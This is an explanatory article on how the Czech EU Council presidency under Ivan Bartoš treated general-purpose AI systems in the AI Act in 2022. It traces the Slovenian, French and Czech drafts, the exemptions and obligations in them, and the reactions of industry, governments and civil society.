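# Ivan Bartoš and the Czech presidency's treatment of general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

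## How general-purpose AI entered the draft AI Act, April 2021 to June 2022

Ivan Bartoš is a Czech politician who chaired meetings of the European Union's telecommunications ministers in the second half of 2022, when the member states' governments agreed their position on the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU's general law on AI. One difficulty was how to treat general-purpose AI systems, which their makers intend for widely applicable functions, such as recognising speech or answering questions, and which other companies can build into many different products. Under the ministers' agreed position, these systems would have come under the Act's strict requirements for high-risk AI only after the European Commission had settled, in later rules, how those requirements should apply. Slovenia and France had already drafted nearly opposite proposals for how the Act should treat these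 systems.

### How the EU makes a law, and what a presidency does

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU then amend and must both adopt. Voters elect the Parliament's members, while the Council consists of ministers from the member states. On the AI Act the two decide "on an equal footing", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the proposal. Each first settles its own position, known in the Council's case as a general approach. Negotiators from the Council, the Parliament and the Commission then work out a single text in meetings called trilogues. The Commission adopted its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the Council unanimously agreed its general approach on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament voted its position on 14 June 2023, according to the Council of the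 EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024).

The member states take turns chairing the Council's meetings for six months each. The state in the chair, called the Council presidency, sets the agenda, collects the other governments' comments and redrafts the proposal in compromise texts meant to win their agreement. This gives it real influence, because it chooses which comments to take up and how to word the changes. But it can't adopt anything by itself. A general approach on a law like this one needs the support of at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and the next presidency can rewrite anything the ministers have not yet agreed.

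Slovenia held the Council presidency from July to December 2021. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) lists the work done under Slovenia: eight meetings of the working party on telecommunications (the national officials who negotiate such laws), six online workshops and an informal meeting of ministers. On 12 October the Slovenian presidency gave governments two weeks to comment in writing on the first 29 articles. Eighteen replied, and the presidency drafted its first compromise text from their comments and the earlier discussions. Because time was short, the text covered only Articles 1 to 7, three annexes and a few connected provisions. France took over most of the rest in January 2022.

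Bartoš studied information science and librarianship at Charles University in Prague and worked in the IT industry before the Czech Pirate Party elected him its chairman in 2009. He led the party until 2014, with one short interruption, and again from 2016 to 2024, and he has sat in the Czech lower house since 2017. In late 2021 he joined Petr Fiala's government as Deputy Prime Minister for Digitalisation and Minister of Regional Development. The digital portfolio made him chair of the EU telecommunications ministers when the Czech Republic took over the Council presidency in July 2022. The Slovenian and French texts were both written before he became chair. Fiala had him dismissed in September 2024 over the troubled introduction of a digital system for building permits.

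### A proposal that sorts AI by purpose

The Commission's April 2021 proposal would regulate AI according to its use. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, require disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and leave most applications alone, including spam filters and video games. The strict requirements would apply to two kinds of high-risk AI systems. The first are safety components of products that already need an outside check before sale, for instance in robot-assisted surgery. The second are systems for uses listed in an annex, such as scoring exams, checking travel documents or assessing the reliability of evidence.

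A system's "intended purpose" decides whether it belongs in either group. This is the use the provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The European Commission explained in the proposal's *Explanatory Memorandum* that it had taken this approach from existing product safety law, and that a system's function alone would therefore not settle its classification. For example, software that ranks texts might be high-risk if it is intended for hiring but harmless if it is intended for a library.

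For high-risk systems, Title III, Chapter 2 of the proposal sets out these requirements:

- **Article 8, compliance.** The system must meet all the requirements of the chapter, and its intended purpose counts in working out what that takes.
- **Article 9, risk management.** The provider identifies the foreseeable risks, estimates them for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, and reduces them until what remains is acceptable. This goes on for as long as the system is in use. Testing must come before sale, against measures that the provider has fixed in advance.
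- **Article 10, data.** Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. They must suit the setting in which people will use the system, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- **Article 11, technical documentation.** Before sale, the provider writes a file from which the authorities can check compliance, and then keeps it up to date.
- **Article 12, record-keeping.** The system must log events automatically while it runs.
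- **Article 13, transparency.** Users must receive instructions that let them interpret the system's output and know its limits.
- **Article 14, human oversight.** People must be able to supervise the system in use, and to step in or stop it.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The system must perform well enough for its purpose and withstand errors and attacks.

All this assumes that someone has named a purpose. Suppose a firm offers a language model that can write recipes and rank job applications, but mentions neither use in its instructions. The model then has no high-risk purpose, so the firm has none of the duties above. A smaller company that builds a hiring tool on the model has all of them, including responsibility for the quality of training data it may never have seen. Declaring the model high-risk without changing the rest of the chapter would not be enough,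 because the risk assessment in Article 9 and the choice of data in Article 10 also depend on the intended purpose.

The proposal let the Commission add entries to the annex of high-risk uses to keep up with new technology, but this power had the same limit. New entries had to fall within eight listed areas, and the first thing the Commission had to consider was again the system's intended purpose, so a system without a particular use still had no place on the list.

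*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) described purpose as one of the foundations of the draft Act, and general-purpose systems as a possible exception, since users can adapt them to an indeterminate number of objectives with varying levels of risk. Its example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on the language model GPT-3. The game had one purpose, but with the right prompts players could also use the rest of GPT-3's abilities. This is awkward for a law that relies on the provider's own description, because a regulator could not tell from even an honest description what the system could do.

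By the autumn of 2021, some governments had raised issues close to that of general-purpose AI. In the comments that the Slovenians collected, published as the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Belgium remarked that AI systems "can be repurposed for various uses with their own specificities", although it was arguing about how far one law for all sectors should accommodate particular ones, such as policing. The Czech Republic went further and questioned whether the EU needed a single law for all sectors. It wrote that nobody had sufficiently proved that separate laws for each sector would not work, and it asked for a proper analysis of the effects on those sectors. These comments predate Bartoš's time in office, so they are evidence of existing Czech caution about the Act, not of his own views.

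### The Slovenian text: outside the Act until someone supplies a purpose

Slovenia's compromise text of 29 November 2021 applied the Commission's logic that duties under the Act depend on an AI system's purpose, so a general-purpose system, treated as having none, would carry no duties. A new recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law) stated that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Under a new Article 52a, placing a general-purpose AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it would not "by themselves only" bring the system under the Act, whether or not the software was open source.

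The words "by themselves only" matter because the article's next two paragraphs set out when the Act would apply. Anyone who marketed such a system under their own name for a regulated purpose, or used it for one, would count as the provider of a regulated system. So would anyone who built it into another system with a regulated purpose, with or without modifying it. The Slovenian text therefore left general-purpose AI systems outside the Act unless someone gave them a regulated purpose, and it placed the whole legal burden on whoever did so. A hospital or school that used a general model for a high-risk purpose could have taken on a provider's duties.

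The original developer had very few obligations. According to the recital, providers of general-purpose AI systems should cooperate "as appropriate" with downstream companies and users to help them comply. But recitals help to interpret a law and don't create obligations, and Article 52a contained no such duty. A company could ask the developer for information about the training data, but Article 52a gave it no right to an answer.

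### The French text: direct duties, with a way out

The French presidency reversed this in the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) of 13 May, which replaced Article 52a with three new articles, 4a to 4c. According to the covering note, the change was meant to better balance duties between those who provide general-purpose AI systems and those who use them to make high-risk ones. Officials from the member states discussed the draft four days later, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The presidency then included the articles, almost unchanged, in a consolidated draft of the entire Act, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) of 15 June (document 10069/22).

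The French also moved the definition from the recitals into the law itself. The Slovenian text had defined a general-purpose AI system as one "able to perform" generally applicable functions. The French version defined it as one that the provider *intends* to perform such functions, and gave image and speech recognition, question answering and translation as examples. This made the provider's intention central again, although under the June draft these systems still had no intended purpose in the legal sense. The definition was also loose; Uuk and colleagues thought it might cover methods as simple as linear regression.

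Article 4a subjects general-purpose AI systems only to the requirements of Article 4b, the Act's bans and its disclosure rules. The Article 4b requirements apply even if the provider sells the system as a pre-trained model that the customer will fine-tune, so a developer cannot avoid them by arguing that the product is unfinished.

The main provision, Article 4b, covered every general-purpose AI system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Few general-purpose systems seem to fall outside this test, since one that recognises images or answers questions could end up in border control or in the marking of exams. Systems that met the test had to comply with Article 9 on risk management, Article 10 on data, Article 11 on documentation, parts of Article 13 on information for users, and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. To make these articles workable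 for systems without an intended purpose, the French added a rule that references to the intended purpose should be read as references to the system's possible use as a high-risk system. This closed the gap in the Commission's scheme, but a provider who took the rule literally would have to manage the risks of every high-risk use that customers might think of, which became a main complaint of the draft's critics later in 2022.

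The list omits Article 12 on logs and Article 14 on human oversight, and the covering notes don't explain why. A plausible reason is that both depend on where the system is used. A model's developer can hardly decide, for example, who in a hospital should oversee its output. A small change between May and June fits this explanation. The May draft applied points (a) to (e) of Article 13(3), which lists what the instructions must contain, but the June draft dropped point (d), which covers human oversight measures in the Commission's proposal.

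The procedure was also lighter than for an ordinary high-risk system. The provider would assess its own compliance, without an outside body, and could skip the part of the assessment that deals with a quality management system. It would sign a declaration of conformity, monitor the system after sale and keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. Cooperation, which Slovenia had only recommended, became mandatory, and providers of general-purpose AI systems would have to give companies further along the chain the information they needed to comply, with protection for trade secrets. The May draft also exempted micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from the whole of Article 4b.

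Article 4c exempts a provider from all of Article 4b if the provider has explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or other information accompanying the system. The exclusion must be in good faith, and it is invalid if the provider has "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider who detects or hears of "statistically significant trends of market misuse" must take all necessary measures to prevent further misuse.

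The wording makes it hard to judge how broad this exemption was. On a generous reading, a developer could have avoided all of Article 4b's requirements by adding one sentence to the manual. On a strict reading, almost no one could have used the exemption, because the developer of a capable and popular model nearly always has some reason to expect that customers will ignore the manual. The draft does not define "sufficient reasons" or say whether a provider who discovers widespread misuse loses the exemption or only has to act against the misuse. Market surveillance authorities and courts would have had to decide.

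On 17 June 2022, the French presidency asked the working party to take note of the consolidated draft, but ministers had not agreed to it when the French term ended two weeks later. The Czech presidency therefore inherited a complete text that was not binding. It later rewrote parts of it, including the direct application of the requirements in Article 4b.

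## What the Czech presidency proposed, July to December 2022

General-purpose AI was not among the Czech presidency's first concerns. The presidency prepared the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) for a meeting of national officials on 5 July. In it, the presidency asked for direction on four issues: how to define an AI system, which systems to classify as high-risk, how to organise enforcement, and how to word the exclusion for national security. It also repeated its aim of a general approach in December. The paper does not discuss the French articles on general-purpose AI, which were then about a month old.

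The presidency was, however, already considering implementing acts, the legal tool it later applied to general-purpose AI systems. These are binding rules that the Commission adopts, under powers given by a law, on how to apply that law. One option in the paper was to define AI briefly in the Act and let the Commission specify the techniques in implementing acts. Another was to let the Commission use implementing acts to specify when an AI system's output matters enough to a decision for the system to count as high-risk. The Czech drafts included both ideas.

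Officials discussed the presidency's second compromise text on 20 July. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), the version circulated for comment, still contained the French presidency's Articles 4a to 4c, which applied selected high-risk requirements directly to general-purpose AI systems. Governments had until 2 September to send written comments on the whole text. The presidency then issued its third text in two parts and left general-purpose AI for the second part.

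### The change of 23 September

That later part, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* of 23 September 2022 (document 12549/22), no longer applied the high-risk requirements directly to general-purpose AI systems. These systems would have to meet the requirements only from the date on which the Commission's implementing acts applied, and those acts would "specify and adapt" the requirements for them. The presidency also proposed allowing the Commission to specify what information providers of these systems must share with other companies.

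Under the revised exemption in Article 4c, a provider could escape Article 4b by excluding "all" high-risk uses. The July text had "any", which might have let a provider argue that excluding one such use was enough. The presidency also dropped the French threshold of "statistically significant trends" for acting against misuse, but let the provider match its response to the scale of the misuse and the seriousness of the risks.

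The fourth text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* of 19 October 2022 (document 13102/22), made smaller changes. The Commission would also have to consider the "specificities of the AI value chain", meaning the series of companies that develop a system, build on it and sell the result. This matters because a model's developer knows the training data, while its customer knows where people will use the product. The presidency also added breaches by providers of general-purpose AI systems to the list of infringements that could lead to fines, and described their absence from the September list as an omission. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that fines under the November text could reach €20 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover.

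Officials discussed the October draft on 25 October and 8 November, and the presidency sent out its final version on 11 November, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022). That version became the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) of 25 November (document 14954/22), which went to the ministers. The two previous drafts had deferred the high-risk requirements but not the provider's related duties, so a company might have had to certify that its system met requirements that did not yet apply to it. The final version corrected this by making the requirements and the duties start at the same time.

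### Why the presidency wanted to wait

In September the presidency said it wanted to tailor the Act to the characteristics of general-purpose AI systems, taking into account technical feasibility and market and technological developments. It gave no example of a requirement that providers could not meet, but risk management is a likely one. The presidency kept the French rule that replaces a system's intended purpose with its possible high-risk uses, so the Commission would have had to make that rule workable in the implementing act.

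The argument that the market is changing is easier to follow. The Commission can amend an implementing act without changing the AI Act itself, which would take a new proposal and the agreement of both Parliament and Council. But under this approach, companies would not know their duties when the Act was adopted.

The note accompanying the final text added a political reason: with an implementing act, the member states would be properly involved and "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied. They would do so through the examination procedure, in which a committee of their representatives votes on the Commission's draft. Article 74 of the Czech text refers for the details to the EU's general regulation on such committees, Regulation 182/2011, under which there are three possible results:

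- **A qualified majority in favour.** The Commission must adopt the act.
- **A qualified majority against.** The Commission may not adopt it, but can send the committee an amended draft or take the original to an appeal committee.
- **No qualified majority either way.** The Commission may usually go ahead, but not if a simple majority of the committee's members opposes the draft or if the act concerns the protection of human health or safety.

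"Final say" therefore fairly describes the governments' collective power, since enough of them could stop a draft. It describes any single government's power less accurately, and the committee could not write its own act if the Commission did not produce one.

The Parliament would have had less influence. Under the Czech text, the Commission could change the list of high-risk uses through delegated acts, which either the Parliament or the Council can block by objecting within three months. The Parliament cannot block an implementing act. It can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers, but the Commission does not have to change or withdraw the act. Using implementing acts for general-purpose AI would thus have moved the main decisions to a process in which national governments had a vote but the Parliament did not.

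### How the final articles worked

Article 3(1b) keeps the French definition of general-purpose AI systems, which depends on the functions the provider intends. Its examples also include audio and video generation and pattern detection, and it covers open-source software. By November the presidency had dropped the French draft's sentence under which these systems had no intended purpose.

Article 4a still made Article 4b the main source of duties for general-purpose AI systems, including pre-trained models. Since October, it had also confirmed that providers could join regulatory sandboxes, where they test systems under official supervision, and sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

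Article 4b(1) still covers every general-purpose AI system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The Commission would have had to adopt the implementing acts for these systems within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Under Article 85, most of the Act, including Article 4b, would have applied 36 months after entry into force. If the Commission had adopted an implementing act at its deadline, providers would probably have had another 18 months to prepare.

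The article has no fallback for a missed deadline. If the Commission adopted nothing, or the committee rejected its draft, the high-risk requirements would have no date of application and would not take effect for general-purpose AI systems. A rule applying the old French list after 18 months would have prevented this.

**Article 4b(2) to (4)** keeps the lighter French procedure, in which the provider assesses its own system. The provider checks its technical documentation against the requirements, then checks that its development process and monitoring after sale match the documentation. The system can then carry the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

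**Article 4b(5)** keeps the French duty to cooperate with companies further along the chain and to inform them. The Commission "may" specify the information in a further implementing act, but this is the only substantial duty in Article 4b that would have taken effect with the rest of the Act even without one.

Article 4c keeps the exemption for providers that exclude all high-risk uses in good faith. The exemption covers all of Article 4b, including the duty to inform. An exclusion is invalid if the provider has "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse, but the Czech text still does not define that phrase. The implementing act would come first, so a company could read its new duties before deciding whether to exclude high-risk uses.

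Article 55a(3) keeps the French exemption for micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, unless they have partner or linked enterprises. The presidency added this condition in September so that larger companies could not avoid the duties by working through small ones. Under the EU's definition, medium-sized enterprises have fewer than 250 employees and stay below certain financial limits. A small laboratory with a capable model could therefore have qualified, but normally not if a large technology company owned a quarter of it.

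### Where the explanation and the articles differ

The September and November covering notes both said that the implementing act would be based on a "detailed impact assessment", a study of the rules' likely costs and effects. The Council's press release on the general approach, *Council of EU* (2022), repeated this. Open Future, a think tank, also treated the assessment as part of the proposal, quoting the promise in a short notice, *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022), on the day the September text appeared.

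The articles contain no such promise. Article 4b(1) requires the Commission to consider the systems' characteristics, technical feasibility, the value chain, and market and technological developments. Recital 12c, which explains the article, does not mention an impact assessment. Nor do the provisions where one might expect one: Article 58 on the advisory board of member states, Article 74 on the committee procedure and Article 84 on the review of the Act.

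The November note also promised a consultation, which has more support in the text. The board could advise the Commission on draft implementing acts, and under Article 56 a permanent subgroup of companies, civil society organisations and researchers would advise the board.

The Commission might well have carried out an impact assessment anyway. In a 2016 agreement on law-making with the Parliament and the Council, it committed to assessing implementing measures that it expects to have significant effects. But that general commitment is weaker than a condition in the Act, because a company could not have relied on Article 4b to challenge the implementing act for lack of an assessment.

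The notes and the articles also differ on how many requirements would apply. The November note refers to "certain requirements" for high-risk AI, which suggests a selection like the French one. Article 4b(1) of the Czech text instead refers to all of Title III, Chapter 2 (Articles 8 to 15). This adds record-keeping under Article 12, human oversight under Article 14 and the rest of Article 13. The presidency therefore postponed the duties but gave the Commission a longer list of requirements to work from.

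How much this would have mattered depends on the meaning of "adapt". The Commission could perhaps have reduced the human oversight requirement to almost nothing for a language model, but it is less clear that it could have dropped the requirement altogether, because under Article 4b(1) the systems "shall comply" with the chapter and the Commission decides only how it applies. The presidency did not explain the longer list. It may have wanted to leave the selection to the Commission.

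### A job-screening tool under the French and Czech texts

Suppose a large company, the developer, sells access to a language model. Another firm, the toolmaker, uses the model to build software that reads job applications and ranks candidates for employers. Screening applicants is a high-risk use under the Act. The developer has neither advertised the model for hiring nor excluded this use.

| | French text, June 2022 | Czech text, November 2022 |
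|---|---|---|
| Start of the developer's main duties | When the Act applies | When the implementing act applies |
| Requirements for the model | Articles 9, 10, 11 and 15, and parts of 13 | Articles 8 to 15, as adapted by the Commission |
| Information for the toolmaker | Required | Required, even without an implementing act |
| Requirements for the finished tool | All of Articles 8 to 15 | All of Articles 8 to 15, unless its output is purely accessory |

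Under the French text, the developer has duties even before it meets the toolmaker, because its model "may be used" to screen applicants. It must consider the risks of that use, check its training data for bias, test the model's accuracy and document the results. The toolmaker must then make the finished product comply, including the requirements for logs and human oversight, but it can build on the developer's work.

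If the Commission adopts its implementing act on time, the Czech text could have a similar result. The Commission would decide how to divide the work. For example, it might require the developer to document where its training data came from, and leave the toolmaker to test whether the rankings disadvantage women or older applicants. Such a division could be more sensible than the French one, since the developer does not know which jobs or countries the tool will serve.

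If instead the committee rejects the draft and there is still no implementing act when the Act begins to apply, the toolmaker must meet every requirement, while the developer need only cooperate and provide information. That help may not be enough, because the toolmaker needs to know whether the training data are biased. Nobody has required the developer to examine the data, and Article 4b(5) does not clearly oblige it to do new research for a customer.

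Under the exemptions, a developer does not have to give the toolmaker any information under Article 4b if it excludes all high-risk uses in good faith or qualifies as a small firm without larger partners. The toolmaker could still ask for this information in a contract, if it had the bargaining power. A developer that excluded hiring in its instructions while its sales staff tried to sell to recruitment firms would fail the good-faith test, and Article 4b would apply to it.

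The Czech text also narrowed the high-risk category. A system for a listed use would not count as high-risk if its output was purely accessory to the decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. This exception might cover software that only puts job candidates' employment dates into a table, but probably not software that ranks the candidates. The maker of an exempt tool would have no high-risk duties and no claim to information under Article 4b(5). The developer's general-purpose model would remain within Article 4b, because other customers could still use it for high-risk purposes.

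### Adoption, and what Bartoš said

On 18 November the member states' ambassadors to the EU unanimously agreed to send the final text to the telecommunications ministers without changes. Agence Europe reported this as the Council's adoption of its position, but the ministers made the formal decision on 6 December, at a meeting Bartoš chaired. The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022) records that the ministers unanimously supported the presidency's proposal as a balanced compromise, and that they hoped the Act would set a global standard. It does not mention general-purpose AI.

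Bartoš called the agreement "a delicate balance which will boost innovation and uptake" of AI while fully respecting citizens' fundamental rights. In a EURACTIV report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he also said the text took account of the member states' key concerns and kept the same balance. Both remarks concern the Act as a whole.

A brief search of Czech government and press sources, in Czech and English, found no statement by Bartoš specifically about general-purpose AI. The Czech government's newsletter *Česko v digitální Evropě* (20 December 2022), on the results of the presidency, credits Czech diplomats with negotiating the compromise and Bartoš with chairing the ministers' meeting. Its summary of the Act covers chatbots, social scoring and regulatory sandboxes, but not the deferred rules for general-purpose AI.

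## How industry, governments and civil society responded in 2022

Czech industry and a group of eleven rights organisations each sent Ivan Bartoš an open letter about the AI Act in the autumn of 2022. Only the industry letter discussed general-purpose AI. The rights organisations, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and European Digital Rights, wrote to Bartoš and the other telecommunications ministers on 17 October. In Amnesty International's *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022), they asked for a full ban on remote biometric identification and for public authorities to register every AI system they use. They also asked the presidency to delete the exception for systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision, because companies could use it to argue that their products were not high-risk. They cited the July draft, which still contained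 the French rules on general-purpose AI, so their silence on the subject does not show that they approved of the later deferral.

The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic's *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) is dated 7 November, the day before officials last discussed the text. The Confederation's AI platform wrote it with companies and academics, and addressed it to Bartoš, Industry Minister Jozef Síkela and European Affairs Minister Mikuláš Bek. The signatories urged the government to prioritise the quality of the Act over the number of laws it could conclude during its presidency. Four days later the presidency sent out its final version, which kept the deferral.

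### Whether general-purpose AI belonged in the Act

In an annex to the letter, the Confederation asked that the Act have no section on general-purpose AI. It argued that the Commission's original text already covered risky uses and that everything else should stay outside the Act. It also complained that the Czech text did not amend the French proposal. That was true of the July draft and of the first part of the third draft, which left these articles for later, but on 23 September the presidency had replaced direct application with implementing acts. The Confederation was resending comments it had already made on the third draft, and had probably written them before the second part appeared. As a result, it criticised implementing acts in the letter but direct application in the annex.

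On 27 September, ten associations led by BSA (2022), which represents software companies, had also called for general-purpose AI to be left out of the Act. They argued in a joint statement that including it would overturn the Act's risk-based approach, put "virtually impossible" duties on low-risk AI, and harm open-source development and the use of AI in Europe. Bordelon (2022) reported in Politico, in *Tech Lobby Urges EU to Avoid Regs on "General AI"*, that the groups were warning against the Czech proposal, although BSA's announcement refers to work in both the Council and the Parliament.

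The associations' objection about low-risk uses had merit, because Article 4b covers any general-purpose AI system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose. A translation system could come under it even if nearly all its customers translate menus, because a border agency might use it too. The level of risk is also not among the factors the Commission would have had to consider when adapting the requirements. Bitkom's *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), a paper from the German digital industry association, proposed adding it, along with the systems' benefits.

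Some researchers disputed the assumption that general-purpose AI is low-risk until someone puts it to a dangerous use. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* presents a policy brief by researchers from the institute, the Mozilla Foundation and elsewhere, with more than 50 signatories. The researchers argued that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and that the Act must not exempt it. The brief addressed the Act as a whole rather than the Czech text.

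Allied for Startups' *AI Act & startups*, published on 2 December 2022, addressed the final Czech text but overstated what it required. The group wrote that all general-purpose AI would have to comply with most of the Act's requirements before sale, whatever the risk. It mentioned neither the implementing act nor the exemptions. It mainly argued that compliance costs would keep start-ups from becoming providers, but the exemption for small and medium-sized enterprises would have covered many of them.

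Allied for Startups' argument is stronger for start-ups that buy general-purpose AI. A large developer could escape Article 4b by excluding all high-risk uses, and a start-up building a medical or hiring product would then have to find another supplier. The group worried that providers would impose such restrictions. BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, went further in a statement of 30 November, predicting that Europe would be "cut off" from systems that use general-purpose AI in high-risk areas. That prediction seems too strong, since some suppliers would have had good commercial reasons to comply and serve those markets.

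### The objection to waiting

The Confederation also objected to the timing, writing that the Council would "prolong legal uncertainty" and slow the development of AI in Europe if it left key questions to later implementing acts. Bitkom agreed eight days after the ministers adopted their position. It called the choice of requirements a "central question" and thought it wrong to remove it from the legislative process, given the possible consequences for companies.

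Creative Commons, the non-profit known for its open copyright licences, was more sympathetic. In *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022), it acknowledged that lasting rules are hard to write and welcomed the plan to tailor them, but feared that the delay in clarifying them could become a significant barrier to innovation and sharing.

This criticism is fair, because the text had no fallback if the Commission missed its 18-month deadline. But until the high-risk duties were specified, companies did not have to pay to comply with them. The Confederation's own request would also have caused delay, because it wanted the Council to take more time over the whole Act.

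BusinessEurope also criticised an implementing act, in its case the one on classifying high-risk systems. On general-purpose AI, it asked for an impact assessment in full consultation with everyone affected. The presidency had promised this only in its covering notes. In its redraft, Bitkom added both the assessment and regular consultation to Article 4b(1), but wrote only that the EU institutions "should" carry them out.

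Germany had similar concerns about investment, but its formal statement does not include them. Table.Media's *AI Act still about details* (2022) reported that Germany had agreed to the text at ambassador level but still hoped for adjustments. In the Council of the European Union's *Statement by Germany* (2022), the German government supports the text, sees "some need for improvements" and refers to its written comments of 8 November. The statement does not mention general-purpose AI.

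According to EURACTIV's *Tech Brief* (2023), Germany warned that providers of general-purpose AI systems might face problems that would lead them to delay investment and innovation. It wanted the requirements for these providers to be predictable, relevant and proportionate, and found responsibilities along the supply chain difficult to trace. Germany still supported the general approach and hoped for changes in the trilogues.

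### Whether the developer or the deploying firm should carry the duties

The main argument for putting duties on the developer is that it has access its customers lack. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model usually can't inspect the training data and can test the model only from outside. The developer can inspect the data and test the model from inside, and can do this once, so that hundreds of customers don't each have to attempt the same work with less information. Belgium drew on part of this argument in the Council of the European Union's *BE comments on second part of third compromise proposal on AIA* (2022), writing that companies would not need a full new conformity assessment of their own if they could refer to the developer's.

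Industry replied that developers know too little about how customers will use their systems. The Confederation estimated that one piece of general-purpose software could have hundreds or thousands of applications, which no provider could fully anticipate. The US government made a similar argument in its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), an informal statement of its position. It said that suppliers may know little about how and in what context their systems are later used, so making them all follow the Act's risk-management rules would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible".

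EURACTIV's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022) reported that the US had sent the paper to officials in some EU capitals and the Commission, and that it largely repeated comments from March. The paper is dated October, but its section on general-purpose AI treats the presidency's changes of 23 September as still to come, so it criticises the French rules, as the Czech annex does.

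The visibility argument is strong against Article 9, on risk management, because a developer can hardly estimate the harm from a hiring tool without knowing the jobs, the applicants and how far the employer relies on the ranking. It is weaker against Articles 10 and 11, because a developer can document where its data came from and look for obvious gaps before it has any customers. The Act also lists the high-risk uses, so the developer would not have to study every possible application. The Confederation therefore went too far in concluding that, without a known purpose, providers could not comply with "any of the requirements for high risk".

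The final Czech text partly addressed these objections, since it would have let the Commission divide the work between the two firms in the implementing act. But the presidency kept the rule that developers must consider possible high-risk uses.

The Confederation wanted whoever decides a system's intended purpose to become its provider, much as in the Slovenian text. It expected developers to help their customers out of commercial interest and opposed a legal duty to cooperate. It did suggest giving firms that deploy high-risk AI a right to demand a written agreement on the developer's obligations, modelled on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. This right would apply only if the developer had agreed to supply the system for a high-risk use. A small firm dealing with a dominant supplier would still have little power to get that consent.

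Creative Commons preferred a legal duty for developers to give downstream companies the information they need to comply, and to cooperate continuously with those they have an ongoing relationship with. Open-source developers would also provide information, but would not be responsible for later uses, because they have even less control over who adapts their work. This seems a reasonable way to share existing knowledge, but it helps a company less if its supplier has never checked its own data for bias, because there is no result to pass on.

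The rights organisations also wanted more duties for deployers of high-risk AI, including publishing a fundamental rights impact assessment before use, but did not ask for fewer duties on developers in return.

### Information, trade secrets and registration

Belgium's comments, dated 10 October, responded to the September draft and supported a Danish proposal. Belgium accepted that the Commission would adapt the high-risk requirements later, and concentrated on what companies further along the chain would be able to find out. The final text took up some of its requests:

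| Belgium's request | Final Czech text |
|---|---|
| Confirm that providers can join regulatory sandboxes and codes of conduct | Included |
| Require the Commission to specify what information providers must share, within 18 months | Not included: the Commission "may" do so |
| Consider how responsibilities are distributed along the value chain when specifying that information | Partly: the Commission must consider the value chain when adapting the high-risk requirements |
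| Register general-purpose AI systems in the EU database | Not included: only certain high-risk systems on the Act's list |
| Let companies rely on the database when a provider cannot share information without revealing trade secrets | Not included |

The two changes that match Belgium's requests, on sandboxes and the value chain, first appeared in the October draft. The Council of the EU does not credit any government with them in its covering note, so others may have asked for the same things. After the ministers' decision, Open Future wrote that the provisions had not changed since late September, which is right about the deferral but overlooks these additions.

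Registration would have partly eased the trade-secret problem. Belgium suggested that only authorities would see sensitive details, while other companies could refer to the developer's conformity assessment through the database. A toolmaker would then know that an assessment existed, but not necessarily what the developer had found in its training data. Because developers would assess their own systems, the entry would not have given the toolmaker an independent check.

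The US also worried about trade secrets. It recommended deleting Articles 4b(5) and 4c to the extent that they forced providers to disclose confidential information or let others use their intellectual property, and it wanted providers to be compensated for any disclosure. The concern about Article 4b(5) is understandable because the article requires providers to share "necessary" information but protects trade secrets only "as appropriate". It does not explain what happens when the two conflict.

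Article 4c, by contrast, is an exemption and does not require companies to disclose anything to other companies. Deleting it would have removed an exemption that American developers could use. EURACTIV summarised the US position as a push for a broader exemption for general-purpose AI, so the request to delete Article 4c looks like a mistake.

### The dispute over the exclusion clause

Bitkom wanted to keep Article 4c and make it easier to use. Under the Council's text, an exclusion of high-risk uses is invalid if the provider has "sufficient reasons" to think customers may misuse the system. Bitkom proposed that the exclusion should instead be invalid when the provider promotes the system for high-risk uses. Suppose a provider excludes hiring in its instructions but knows that many recruiters use its model anyway. It would probably lose the exemption under the Council's text, but keep it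 under Bitkom's as long as it did not advertise to recruiters.

A developer could use such a clause to avoid its duties on paper while customers carried on as before. Both versions partly address this risk by requiring good faith and action against misuse. Bitkom suggested that this action might mean notifying the customer or, where technically possible, blocking it at an authority's request. If a developer already knows that misuse is widespread, a notice would be a weak substitute for testing the model.

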